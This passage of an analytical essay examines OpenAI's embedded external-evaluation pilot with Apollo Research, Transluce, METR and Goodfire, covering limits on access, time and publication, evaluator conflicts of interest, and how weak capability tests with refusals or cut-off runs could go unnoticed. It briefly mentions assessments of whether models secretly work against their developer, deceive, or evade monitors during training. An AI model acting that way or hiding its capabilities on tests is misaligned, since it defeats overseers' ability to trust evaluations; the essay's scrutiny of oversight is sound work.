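| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the models and staff |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work | Narrower than METR had proposed |
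| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four groups plans to re-run a capability test, so nobody in this first phase would find the missing 13 flags. Transluce comes closest. It will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A similar review of hacking tests would catch the refusals and the cut-off runs.

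Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to expand access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

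Messages and conversations are the key evidence for anyone trying to establish intent. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Suppose an engineer told an Apollo researcher that a manager had kept a test's budget small to stay below a threshold. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

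Being allowed to explain those limits is still useful, because it would let readers tell whether an evaluator looked everywhere and found nothing or couldn't look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this permission an essential part of the agreement.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful, now that companies have promised evaluators access. The title's distinction applies to re-runs, because an embedded team with access to every file might still do only an exact re-run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly answers the question by proposing that the work be organised around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. In the invented entry, the claim is that the model can't capture 16 flags, and a serious attempt to falsify it requires stronger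 elicitation.

Access is also of little use without enough time. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, at first for two days on site and eventually for six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI in a separate case.) Six days is about 48 working hours per person, compared with the 160 hours assumed for a single demanding re-run.

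### Who pays the evaluator, and who approves the report

NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Altman's promise. Several of its conditions bear directly on weak tests:

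| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees doing comparable work | Selected models, records and staff |
| Direct one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Approved staff; Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication of findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction on narrow grounds | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information; under Apollo's terms, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

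The letter also rules out evaluators that have other significant business with AI companies, and any payment that depends on the findings. It calls for evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding even if their findings are unflattering. Some of the signatories work for METR and Transluce, which would benefit from such terms. This is a reason to read the letter as a negotiating position as well as a standard, though the conditions are ordinary in financial auditing.

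Goodfire is the hardest of the four assessors to call independent. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work. Its findings may still be correct, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may learn only part of them.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. For re-runs, such a body could give each evaluator a model with a known elicitation gap and check whether the evaluator finds it. Clean reports from an evaluator that kept missing such gaps would be weak evidence,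 because the evaluator would be either unskilled or too accommodating.

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. A leak could help attackers, and prompts, scaffolds and training methods are valuable to competitors. According to Mother Jones, Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it is technically infeasible. A developer with something to hide could cite any of these reasons, and an outsider usually can't check them without seeing what was withheld.

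Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their unpublished test questions from the developer, since a test loses its value once the developer has seen it. They call protecting both sides "mutual privacy". A trusted execution environment can provide some of this privacy by running the test without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the evaluator.

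Much of the information a reader needs to recognise a weak test would be of little use to a competitor, though. A developer could publish the number of attempts, the token limit, and the count of refusals and cut-off runs for every dangerous-capability test, and show the scaffold and prompts only to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.
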